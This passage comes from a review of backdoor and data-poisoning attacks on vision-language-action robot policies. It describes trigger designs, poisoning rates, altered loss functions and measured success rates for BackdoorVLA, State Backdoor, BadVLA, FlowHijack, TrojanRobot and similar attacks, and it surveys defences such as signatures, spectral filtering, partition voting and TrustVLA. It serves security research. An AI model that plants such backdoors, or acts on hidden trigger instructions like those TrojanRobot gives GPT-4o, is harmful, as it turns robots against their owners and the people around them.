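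*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on several VLAs under shared conditions and added a new one, BackdoorVLA. Its trigger combines the word "\*magic\*" with an object (a popcorn container in simulation, a blue cube on the real arm). When both are present, the robot is meant to carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. With 4% of the episodes poisoned, the attack worked in 75% of trials on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast. The average over the three models was only 28% on the most varied group of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the small number of demonstrations per task, which left some variations with too few poisoned examples.

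BackdoorVLA works through altered episodes and needs no special training method, but it is less clearly data-only than the attacks by Zhou and colleagues or Xu, Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that attack success first rose with longer training and then declined. For each model, they chose a training length that balanced attack success against training cost. In a data-only attack, the victim would choose the training length and might train for longer.

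Raising the poisoning rate did not reliably make the attack more successful either. On one group of tasks, π0-fast carried out the attacker's task in 44% of trials at a 2% poisoning rate, 82% at 4% and 41% at 10%. These swings suggest that differences between training runs can matter as much as the poisoning rate, at least in this range.

The word alone also worked better than the object alone, with average success rates of 67% and 46%. Xu, Li and colleagues found the opposite, but only at low poisoning rates, where their word failed. At 5% it succeeded every time. Both results can be right if the model needs a minimum amount of poisoned data to learn a word reliably.

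### The arm's starting position as a trigger

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task as the trigger, because lighting and camera angle don't affect joint readings as they do the appearance of an object such as a cube. In the poisoned episodes, the arm starts from a slightly unusual position and every recorded action is reversed, so a movement to the left becomes one to the right.

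The starting position has to differ enough from the normal one for the model to tell them apart, but not so much that people notice. The researchers use a surrogate model to search for a position that triggers the backdoor reliably, leaves normal behaviour intact and differs as little as possible from the usual start. In this data-only attack, the attacker needs the training data and a surrogate, but no knowledge of the victim's model or control over its training.

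To activate the backdoor, however, someone has to move the arm into the trigger position. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who routinely resets the robot's joints. They argue that placing a visible trigger object in a closed factory would also require an insider. The comparison is fair, but a technician with such access could sabotage the robot in simpler ways. The backdoor's main advantage would be that the failure is hard to trace.

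The researchers tested five policies, including SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. With 10% of the data poisoned, the policies failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials that began from the trigger position. Success in trials without the trigger fell by less than 4 percentage points.

These are by far the highest success rates for any of these attacks on a real arm with several tasks, but any failure by the robot counted as a success for the attacker. Guo and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned policy performs from the same starting position. The success rate of Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned model fell by almost half when it was given an unfamiliar word, and an unfamiliar starting position could also cause failures. The shift in position was meant to be small, so the poison probably caused most of the failures,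 but the paper does not establish how many.

In simulation on LIBERO's longest tasks, a poisoned policy called ACT succeeded in 48.3% of trials from the normal position, so it failed in 51.7%. From the trigger position it failed in 45.7%. By the paper's definition, the attack success rate is therefore 45.7%, even though the robot failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. Li and colleagues similarly warn that when an attack aims only to cause failure, the failures may come from the model's own limitations.

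### From the simulator to a real arm

The table compares the attacks at their main settings. Each group of researchers defined success as the outcome it was trying to cause, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Trigger | What the robot does | Episodes poisoned | Models | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Unusual word | Moves to a fixed position | 0.93% | SmolVLA | – | Task failed in 90 of 90 trials |
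| DropVLA | Red circle; blue cube on the real arm | Opens the gripper | 0.31%; 4% on the real arm | OpenVLA; π0-fast on the real arm | 99% | 20% |
| SilentDrift | Cue during the approach | Drifts off course | Under 2% | Several VLAs | 93% | – |
| Goal-oriented attack | Object on the table | Moves that object to a chosen place | 10% | π0, OpenVLA | 97% and 58% | – |
| BackdoorVLA | Word and object | Does a different task | 4% | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π0-fast | 75%, 52% and 48% | 50% (π0-fast) |
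| State Backdoor | Starting position | Fails the task | 10% | ACT, DP, SmolVLA, π0, OpenVLA | 43–90% | 90–98% |

BackdoorVLA's 50% attack success rate on a real Franka arm may be the most worrying figure in the table, though it is far from the highest. The robot had to pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it where the attacker wanted, and an unpoisoned robot given a different instruction would be unlikely to do that by accident. The same models completed only 60% of ordinary tasks, so the robot was nearly as good at the attacker's task as at its normal work. But the experiment used only a few tasks with the same objects.

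Li and colleagues also tested DropVLA, under its earlier name TabVLA, on the real arm and reported the same 20% success over 200 trials. The two papers share several researchers and describe the same tasks, so the matching results probably come from a single experiment.

Visual triggers were the least reliable outside the simulator. Words and joint positions reach the policy in the same form every time, but someone has to say the word or set the joints. A visual trigger can be an ordinary object that turns up without the attacker's help. If the trigger were a common brand of biscuit, a household robot might eventually see it in someone's kitchen. The attacker would then need no access to the robot, but could not control when or where the backdoor took effect.

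## Attacks on robots that also need control of training

Many published backdoor attacks on robots assume the attacker can do more than poison demonstrations. In these attacks, the attacker trains the model for the victim, changes the loss function, adds a component to the robot's software, or publishes a finished model for others to download.

In ordinary training, a poisoning rate of p gives the triggered examples a weight of p in the average loss. An attacker who runs the training can instead minimise

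L(θ) = (1 − w) · L_clean(θ) + w · L_attack(θ)

with any weight w. Five poisoned recordings can then count for as much as 500. L_attack can also favour things that no recording could express, such as a particular pattern of activity inside the network.

### When an attacker could control training

One way an attacker can control training is by offering it as a service. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes a customer who can't afford to train a large VLA, pays an outside service to do it, and can see little of what the service does. The service can add examples, change the loss and alter the optimisation, but it can't change the model's architecture or how the customer deploys it.

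The backdoor can also come in a downloaded model. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a public VLA and releases the result as an improved version. This is easy to imagine in robotics, where developers often start from a public model such as OpenVLA or π0, and one popular file could reach many robots. But the attacker has to persuade people to choose that file over the original, and many users will then fine-tune it for their own robot, which may weaken the backdoor.

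Both papers call their attacker "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals. Anyone who downloads OpenVLA has that knowledge, including someone who only contributes recordings. Control over training is separate from that knowledge and matters more here.

### Teaching the robot to see the trigger differently

*BadVLA* plants its backdoor in two stages. It treats the policy as a perception part, which turns the camera image into a list of features, followed by parts that turn features and instruction into actions. In the first stage, the attacker keeps a frozen copy of the original model, f_ref, and trains the new model f to minimise

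(1/N) Σ ‖f(x_i) − f_ref(x_i)‖² − α · (1/N) Σ ‖f(x_i + trigger) − f(x_i)‖².

The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the features of a triggered image away from those of the same image without the trigger. α balances the two terms. The cosine similarity between the features of images with and without the trigger, where 1 means they point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

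After this stage the robot could no longer do any task. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations, which restores ordinary performance. These later parts learn to act only on clean features. When the trigger appears, they receive features unlike any they were trained on, and the arm starts normally, then drifts and fails.

No recording in this attack contains a false action, so a poisoning rate has little meaning for it. The attacker also can't choose what the robot does instead of its task.

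The researchers tested the method on OpenVLA with the simulated LIBERO tasks and three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of tasks, about as many as the originals. With a trigger, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task group, and 5% in the other two. The average attack success rate was between 96.1% and 98.3%, depending on the trigger. This rate measures the backdoored model against an unpoisoned one that sees the same trigger, so failures that would have happened anyway don't count. A smaller simulated test on another model, SpatialVLA, gave attack success rates of 87.5% to 100%, but the task completion rates were all multiples of 10%, which suggests very few trials.

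*BadVLA* also tested a data-only attack, pairing triggered images with random actions and training normally. The resulting models failed every ordinary task, and the paper concludes that traditional poisoning doesn't work on VLAs. DropVLA and the goal-oriented attack of Zhou and colleagues contradict that conclusion, since both planted backdoors in OpenVLA through recordings alone and left its ordinary performance almost intact. The *BadVLA* test probably failed because random actions were a poor choice of poison.

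Other groups have since retested BadVLA, with weaker results. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, it made OpenVLA fail 91.2% of triggered tasks, but an unpoisoned OpenVLA failed 32.3% with the same object in view. On the newer π0.5, the poisoned model failed 66.7% and the unpoisoned one 5.9%. An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0, where it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with a white patch as the trigger, but only 11% to 71% with subtler triggers such as an upside-down cup. They suggest that a good vision model represents a cup in much the same way whether it is upright or upside down, so training the model to separate the two works against what it has learned. But their adaptation left out the loss term that keeps the features of clean inputs from changing, so it isn't quite the same attack.

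### Bending a movement as it forms

OpenVLA picks each action from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model picks words. π0 produces continuous motion by a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers ε and changes them step by step into an action chunk A. A variable τ tracks the progress from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), and at each point in between the network predicts the direction to move in. During training it sees a mixture

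A_τ = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A

and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions.

The attack by An and colleagues adds two terms to this training. The first replaces A with a harmful chunk A* when the image contains the trigger, but only while τ is below 0.4. The early steps roughly determine where the movement will go and the later ones refine it, so a wrong direction at the start is enough to produce the harmful movement. A* can be a fixed position in which the arm locks, or the correct movement with a small constant offset. The second term keeps the predicted direction vector at its normal length, so that the arm moves at a normal speed. In one test without this term, the hand's speed reached about three times its usual peak, which a simple speed monitor would catch.

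The attack poisoned 10% of the demonstrations, or five per task. With a white patch as the trigger, the robot failed 87% to 100% of its tasks, depending on the task group and the harmful movement. With an everyday object in an unusual state, such as the upside-down cup, it failed 58% to 100%, and with something in the background, 67% to 100%. Without a trigger, the success rate fell by at most 6 percentage points. The failure rates include failures the trigger didn't cause, and on the longest tasks the original π0 failed about 15% of the time with no trigger. The backdoor was quite specific to the trigger. In one group of tasks, the robot failed every time the cup was upside down but only about 10% of the time when it stood upright or lay on its side.

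An and colleagues also ran the attack on a real Franka arm, with triggers such as a white bag or a person wearing a watch. They report that the robot consistently failed when the trigger was present, but give no success rates.

The researchers trained the backdoored model on clean data for another 10,000 steps, which weakened the backdoor but left it usable. The failure rate with the trigger fell from 100% to 68% on one group of tasks and from 73% to 56% on another.

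The attack may not need the altered loss. The paper reports that attack success drops to 0% without the first added term, but the harmful actions enter the training only through that term, so removing it also removes the poison. Other results in the paper suggest that the altered loss matters less. Dropping the speed term barely changed the success rate, and extending the first term from τ = 0.4 to 0.8, which brings it closer to ordinary training, still gave 100% on the one group tested. Zhou and colleagues also reached 97% on π0 with recordings alone, and their robot had to complete a whole task of the attacker's choosing. Controlling the loss probably helps here mainly by making the motion smoother and harder to notice.

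### An extra component between the robot's parts

Some robots use a language model to break the instruction into steps, a vision model to find the objects, and ordinary code to move the arm, instead of a single trained policy. Other companies often own the models and run them on their own servers, so an attacker may have no way to poison the training data.

The attack in *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) inserts an extra vision-language model between the planner and the vision model. This model passes on object names unchanged unless a trigger, such as a yellow CD, is in view. One version of the attack then swaps the names, so that "put rubbish in bin" becomes "put bin in rubbish". Another makes both names the same, so that nothing moves, and a third substitutes a target of the attacker's choice.

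The simplest version uses a small model that the attacker has fine-tuned on 270 of their own images. The stronger versions involve no training and instead give GPT-4o, a commercial model, hidden instructions about what to do when the trigger appears. None of these versions changes the data used to train the robot's own models, so by the usual definition this is software tampering rather than data poisoning, although Wang and colleagues call it "module-poisoning".

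On a real UR3e arm with 18 instructions, the fine-tuned version of the attack succeeded 17% of the time on average, and the three GPT-4o versions succeeded 35%, 56% and 44% of the time. In simulators the GPT-4o versions reached 86% to 90%. The gap is partly because the attacks rely on the robot's own skills, and the real arm completed only 59% of ordinary tasks without any attack. With the best vision model it completed 89% of them, and the attack that substitutes a target succeeded 83% of the time. With the weakest it completed 31%, and the same attack never worked.

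Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who can add a component to the robot's system but cannot modify or replace any existing part. In practice this restriction makes little difference, because an untrusted provider who can read and rewrite the messages between the planner and the vision model can redirect the arm at any time. The advantage of a visual trigger is that someone in the room can set off the fault without network access.

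### How much of a 1% attack comes from the data

The data-only attack by Zhou and colleagues lost most of its effect when the poisoning rate dropped from 10% to 1%. Two newer papers blame part of this on conflict between the clean and the poisoned examples. Let g_c and g_p be the gradients of the loss on each, and η the size of an update. One step of training on clean data changes the poisoned loss by approximately

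−η · ⟨g_c, g_p⟩.

If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, their inner product is negative and the poisoned loss rises. Even if a model has the capacity to learn both behaviours, training may keep undoing its progress on the rarer one.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call this "gradient interference" and choose their remedy by what the attacker can access. If the attacker controls fine-tuning, the method keeps the two sets of updates apart directly. If the attacker can only supply data, it designs the poison on a stand-in model to reduce the conflict from the start. They report that the robot did what the attacker wanted more than 80% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned. In their tests, the data-only version's success depended on the stand-in. It was above 80% when the stand-in's pretraining on images and text resembled the victim's, but 22.7% and 14.2% with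 two ordinary image classifiers. An attacker who knows which public model the victim starts from could easily find a similar stand-in.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* poisons as little as 1% of the training demonstrations, or five of the 500 for the LIBERO-Spatial tasks. The attack targeted OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA. It aimed to make the robot ignore its instruction whenever a cup was in the scene and put the cup on a plate instead. This worked in 86.4% of 500 trials. Without the cup, the robot completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks, compared with a published 97.6% for the unpoisoned model.

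The attack changes both the trigger and the training. First, the attacker freezes the model and adjusts the cup's texture, size and position in rendered images, so that the model attends to the cup and its output shifts towards the actions the attacker wants. This step takes full knowledge of the model, but a contributor could supply recordings that contain the resulting cup. In the second step, which only someone who runs the training can do, the attacker trains two separate sets of small add-on weights, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones, corrects updates that conflict, and merges everything into a single model.

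The paper tests the two changes together and each one alone, but it doesn't test the case with neither. The closest match to that case is its rerun of Zhou and colleagues' attack, which used the same original cup and the same target movements.

| | Ordinary shared weights | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| Original cup | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Optimised cup | 68.8% | 86.4% |

Optimising the cup accounts for most of the gain, adding 61 to 66 percentage points, while the modified training adds 13 to 18. The modified training matters more for ordinary performance, which rose from 89.2% with the optimised cup and shared weights to 95.2% with both changes.

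These figures suggest that a contributor with no control over training could do far better at 1% than earlier data-only attacks. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the 7.6% run started from different weights and trained for longer than the others. More importantly, the paper doesn't specify whether the 68.8% run kept the loss terms that the full method uses to direct the model's attention to the cup. If it did, a contributor's success rate would probably be lower.

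The backdoor also worked on tasks with no poisoned examples. The five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the ten tasks, and each task made up a tenth of the trials. A backdoor limited to those five tasks could have succeeded in at most 50% of trials, but the success rates were 86.4% and 68.8%. Zhou and colleagues' backdoor had not worked on tasks without poisoned examples.

In the baseline attacks, the robot nearly always reached for the cup but couldn't finish the task. In the rerun of Zhou and colleagues' attack, half of all trials failed between lifting the cup and letting go of it.

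On a real six-joint arm running π0.5, with two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the task it was given in 72. In 80 ordinary trials, it completed its task 48 times, compared with 50 for the unpoisoned model. Its success on the attacker's task ranged from 40% to 70% depending on the original instruction, with only 20 trials for each.

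### When a robot learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, the robot has no recorded action to copy. It tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to maximise the total. For an action a taken in a situation s, that total is roughly

Q(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is what the robot can expect to earn from the next situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

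To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add a trigger to some observations and change the reward that follows. For example, the robot might get a bonus for opening its gripper while the trigger is in view. The bonus has to outweigh everything the robot loses by opening the gripper. If holding on to a cup is worth 10 in total and dropping it is worth 4, the bonus must be above 6 to change the robot's choice.

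This gap varies from moment to moment, so a fixed bonus may work in one task and fail in another. An attacker who sees whole episodes before the robot learns from them can estimate the gap and set the bonus to match. A huge bonus would work almost everywhere, but an owner who checks that rewards stay within their normal range would find it.

The attacker can also tamper with actions without changing the rewards. When the robot tries to open its gripper near the trigger, the attacker's program keeps it closed. The cup arrives safely and the robot receives its usual reward, but the training record lists opening the gripper as the action that earned it.

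Either method requires the attacker to sit between the learning program and the robot or simulator, or to supply the simulator. That is closer to controlling training than to contributing recordings, even if the attacker changes only a few steps. If the robot learns from stored logs, however, a contributor could write false rewards into the file.

### Access compared with effect

The table sets the attacks that need more than data beside two that need only recordings.

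| Attack | What the attacker must control | Demonstrations poisoned | What counts as success | In simulation | On a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Recordings | 0.93% | Task fails | – | 90 of 90 trials |
| Goal-oriented attack | Recordings | 1% | Robot does the attacker's task | 23% | – |
| ATAAT | Recordings and a similar model, or fine-tuning | 5% | Robot does what the attacker wants | Over 80% | – |
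| Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack | The model and its training | 1% | Robot does the attacker's task | 86% | 58% |
| FlowHijack | The loss, and the released model | 10% | Task fails | 58–100% | No rates given |
| BadVLA | The loss and the order of training | No false actions | Task fails | 96–98% | – |
| TrojanRobot | The robot's software | None | Robot does what the attacker wants | 86–90% | 17–56% |

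The poisoning rate is a poor guide to how much access an attack needs. TrojanRobot needs the most access of these attacks but poisons none of the robot's data. Someone who trains and publishes a model controls the entire training set, so poisoning 10% of it is no harder than poisoning 1%, and customers won't check the recordings. The rate matters to a contributor, who has to get each poisoned recording past the dataset's owner. The 68.8% result with shared weights in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* is the most relevant to that attacker, if it holds up under an unmodified loss.

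## Finding poisoned data and limiting its effect

The first chance to stop poisoned data comes before training, when the dataset's owner can check where each file came from and search for examples that look unusual.

### Hashes, signatures and contributor records

Hashes like those now distributed with LAION-400M protect a download only if they come from a source the attacker can't alter. An attacker who can replace both a video in a repository and the list of hashes stored beside it can make them match.

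A digital signature removes this weakness. The publisher computes it from the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the file can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the secret key.

The signature also has to cover everything the model learns from. If a publisher signs only the picture of a stop sign, an attacker can still change its label to "speed limit". Some researchers therefore propose signing each image and its label together. Robot data would similarly need one signature for the whole episode, including the video, the instruction and the recorded actions. Otherwise, an attacker could change a few gripper values in someone else's recording, as in DropVLA, without touching the video.

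A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the data since the key holder signed it. Signatures therefore stop people from tampering with other people's data, for example by buying an expired domain, but they don't stop a contributor from signing poisoned data. Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes would have passed every check if they had come from a contributor with a key, and so would a clean-label picture that the attacker altered before signing.

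Keeping a record of who supplied each example helps more with that. If one episode turns out to be poisoned, the owner can inspect everything else from the same person. The owner can also limit how much each person supplies, but someone with several accounts could get around this, and three episodes would fit under almost any limit.

Deleting a poisoned episode has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. The owner has to roll back to a version of the data or model from before the poison arrived and retrain from there. This requires exact copies of earlier versions, but the public collections for SmolVLA only approximate its training data. When retraining costs too much, the owner has to try to repair the existing model.

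### Searching for a hidden group of images

Contributor records are of little use until the owner has someone to suspect. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a filter that needs no suspect, because it uses a model trained on the poisoned data to find the poison. The owner first trains an ordinary classifier on all the data. For each class, the owner then runs every training image with that label through the model and saves its representation r_i, meaning its features in one of the later layers. With μ for the average representation in the class, and v for the direction in which the representations vary most, each image gets a score:

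s_i = ((r_i − μ) · v)²

The owner also has to assume an upper limit, m, on the number of poisoned images. The filter removes the 1.5 × m highest-scoring images from each class, and the owner trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

In the road-sign example, the images labelled "speed limit" include thousands of real speed-limit signs and a few hundred stop signs with stickers. Because the model responds strongly to the sticker, its representations of the stickered images are close together and away from those of the real speed-limit signs. The representations then vary most along the line joining the two groups. The filter failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, where ordinary photographs already differ too much from one another.

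The method depends on the assumption that the two groups lie far apart compared with the spread within each. Let q be the poisoned share of the class, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / q.

If 10% of the class is poisoned, the condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, it requires about 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

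The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. In their main results, the poisoned models put 74% to 99.9% of marked test images in the attacker's class. After one round of removal and retraining, this rate fell to within 1 percentage point of an unpoisoned model's, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93%. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", which made the clean images more varied.

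In the worst of these runs, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%. A filter therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned example if the attack needs many of them. Missing a few would matter much more against Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, which sometimes worked with three poisoned examples.

The filter also throws away a lot of clean data. With m set to 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, at least 7,000 of which are clean. CIFAR-10 has enough images that this makes little difference, but someone with 320 robot demonstrations might not be able to spare a similar share.

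An attacker can defeat the assumption by making the two groups overlap, as the hidden-trigger backdoor does. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class the filter should examine and set it to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images. In the best case it caught almost half of them.

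This filter is poorly suited to robot demonstrations because they have no class labels. An owner could group episodes by task instead, but clean episodes of the same task vary so much that only very unusual poisoned ones would stand out.

### Many models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned data without trying to find it. The owner splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one image therefore changes only one part, and so at most one model's vote.

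Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 170 vote for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 20 for other classes. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from "stop" to "speed limit" and narrows the gap by two. After 54 changes, "stop" still leads by 116 to 114, but one more would produce a tie. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed images is at most

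(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down.

The 1 allows for a tie that goes against the winner.

Altering one image can change two votes, because the new pixels may move the image to another part, so that one model loses an image and another gains one. The guarantee against 54 changes therefore covers only 27 altered images. For attackers who can change labels but not images, a variant of the method assigns each image to a part without using its label. Each changed label then affects only one vote, so the guarantee covers 54 changed labels.

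The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and the owner can calculate it without a clean copy of the data. If the training set contains no more than 54 inserted images, the models would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also applies to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. For example, if a sticker covers most of the sign, unpoisoned models may misread it too, and the vote would then give the same wrong answer.

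Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of it. With 250 parts, each model trained on CIFAR-10 learns from only about 200 images. The last column below shows how many changes Levine and Feizi could allow and still guarantee a correct answer for half the test images.

| Dataset | Models | What the attacker can do | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
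| MNIST digits | 1,200 | Add or remove images | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | Add or remove images | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | Add or remove images | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | Change labels | 90.3% | 124 |
| German road signs | 50 | Add or remove images | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 400 | Change labels | 95.8% | 176 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data was 92.7% accurate, so guaranteed protection against nine poisoned images lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Gradient matching usually alters 500 images. The vote may well resist more poison than the guarantee covers, but nobody can rely on that. Using more models doesn't necessarily help. With 250 models, each was right only 35% of the time, so the correct class received about 88 votes on average, far fewer than the 170 in the example.

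Voting is much more attractive when only the labels are at risk. Each model can then learn general features from all the pictures and take only the labels from its own part of the data. A company that collects its own photographs but pays outsiders to label them is in roughly this position.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed plan. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection when its models learn in the most data-efficient way, so better voting schemes may not add much. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

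Voting doesn't directly suit a robot policy whose actions are continuous numbers, because two models will almost never output exactly the same ones. Averaging the numbers can be dangerous. If half the models would pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it. Some policies, such as OpenVLA, choose each number from a fixed list, which makes a vote possible. But voting on each number separately could combine the sideways movement of one plan with the forward movement of another.

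Splitting the data is also harder with demonstrations. Dividing Bühler and Schutera's 320 clean episodes among 50 models would leave each model with about six, probably too few to learn the task. The robot would then have to run all 50 models every time it needed an action.

### Repairing a finished model

Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data, so any repair has to start from the model itself. One method, trigger reconstruction, relies on the fact that a backdoor is a shortcut to one class. For each class y, the owner takes clean images of other classes and searches for the patch that minimises

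Σ ℓ(x_i with the patch, y; θ) + λ · (size of the patch).

The first term is small when the patch makes the model output y, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches. In the road-sign model, a patch the size of the sticker is enough to make the model classify any stop sign as "speed limit", while another class might require a patch covering half the sign. An unusually small patch for one class suggests a backdoor. The owner can then paste the patch onto correctly labelled images and train the model to ignore it.

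The search works less well when the trigger is large, and it can't detect targeted poisoning of a single image, which uses no trigger. A robot policy has no list of classes to go through, so the owner would have to guess which harmful movement to look for. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *When Attention Betrays* that triggers spread over several kinds of input often escape methods that search only one. BackdoorVLA uses such a trigger, combining a word with an object.

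Pruning is meant to remove the units of a network that detect a trigger. The owner runs clean images through the model, switches off the units that respond least, and retrains the model briefly to restore accuracy. This works badly if those units also process ordinary inputs. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning ruined a backdoored robot policy's performance on ordinary tasks.

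The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which many users do anyway to adapt it to their own robot, but this may not remove a backdoor. If the backdoor relies on a unit that outputs zero on every clean image, changing the weights that pass on its output doesn't affect the clean loss, so training doesn't change them. Other changes in the network may still disturb the backdoor. This could explain why FlowHijack's backdoor became weaker but remained usable after another 10,000 steps.

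*BadVLA*'s backdoor survived better. The researchers planted it using one group of LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations of another. *BadVLA* reports attack success rates of 71% to 100% on the new tasks. Fu and colleagues also tested INFUSE, an attack designed to survive this kind of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the robot still failed every triggered task. Both attacks require control over training, so these results may overstate how well a backdoor planted through recordings alone would survive.

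### Defences tested on robot policies

Two of the papers that introduced robot backdoors also report tests of defences that act while the robot is running. *BadVLA* reports tests of compressing the camera images and adding noise to them, either of which might destroy a trigger that depends on fine detail. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tested image noise and three ways of checking or changing the instruction. The table gives averages for OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks.

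| Attack | Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Heavy image compression | 99% | 98% |
| BadVLA | Strong image noise | 99% | 94% |
| BackdoorVLA | Image noise | 75% | 76% |
| BackdoorVLA | Random changes to the instruction | 75% | 76% |
| BackdoorVLA | Language model screens the instruction | 75% | 55% |
| BackdoorVLA | Protective text before the instruction | 75% | 0% |

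The protective text was an instruction to perform only normal tasks. This stopped the attack completely, but the robot no longer completed any ordinary tasks, so the defence is useless. Compression and noise failed because a red mug still looks like a red mug in a poor photograph, and the policy recognises it in much the same way.

Of these defences, only screening the instruction helped without disabling the robot, but it left most of the attack intact, even though the trigger was the conspicuous word "\*magic\*". A simple list of permitted words would have caught that word, as well as Bühler and Schutera's "!Imperio", but probably not "carefully", the trigger in DropVLA, because people might use it in ordinary instructions.

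Fu and colleagues designed their 2026 defence specifically for VLAs. They found that a visible trigger makes the model's uncertainty, which normally varies across the image, almost uniform. It also makes the model's later layers attend more to a small area around the trigger.

The owner first records some clean episodes on the robot and calculates a score for how unusual the internal activity is. The highest normal scores set a threshold. If a new camera image's score exceeds it, the defence lists small areas of the image that attracted extra attention in the later layers. It covers each one in turn and recalculates the score. When covering an area brings the score back to normal, the defence fills that area in to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no area has this effect, the robot switches to a safe mode.

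The researchers ran 500 trials on each of the four LIBERO task groups. Average attack success fell from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and to 2.2% for INFUSE. The robot completed 84% to 98% of its tasks with the trigger in view, and almost as many ordinary tasks as before. There were no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for each attack. A method that resets some of the model's weights left attack success at 99.9% for BadVLA and 60.1% for INFUSE.

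They also tested the defence on a real robot arm running π0.5 with a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple block. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored model, trigger and defence | 15 | 24 |

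The defence restored most of the performance lost to the trigger. In the first task, performance also dropped from 26 to 17 with no trigger present, so an owner who knew how well the robot should perform might have noticed a problem before the trigger appeared.

These are the best results so far for a defence of robot policies, but they cover a narrow set of attacks. The defence looks for a small visible trigger, so Fu and colleagues do not claim that it works against triggers made of words or other non-visual signals. Those include "!Imperio" and the unusual starting position in State Backdoor, the triggers in two of the data-only attacks that worked best on real arms. The defence may also work less well when the trigger is an object the robot has to handle. The user also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet may not have.

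In *When Attention Betrays*, Li and colleagues describe a similar defence called Bera. It looks for image regions that differ from those in successful clean episodes and also receive unusual attention in the later layers, then masks them and reconstructs the image. Several researchers worked on both defences, so the two papers are not independent confirmation that the approach works.

Attackers can also adapt once they know what a defence looks for. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* that one detection method caught 96% to 98% of existing robot attacks but only 1% to 18% of attacks with a newer design. Fu and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to their method. A low success rate for existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

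### Limits on the arm itself

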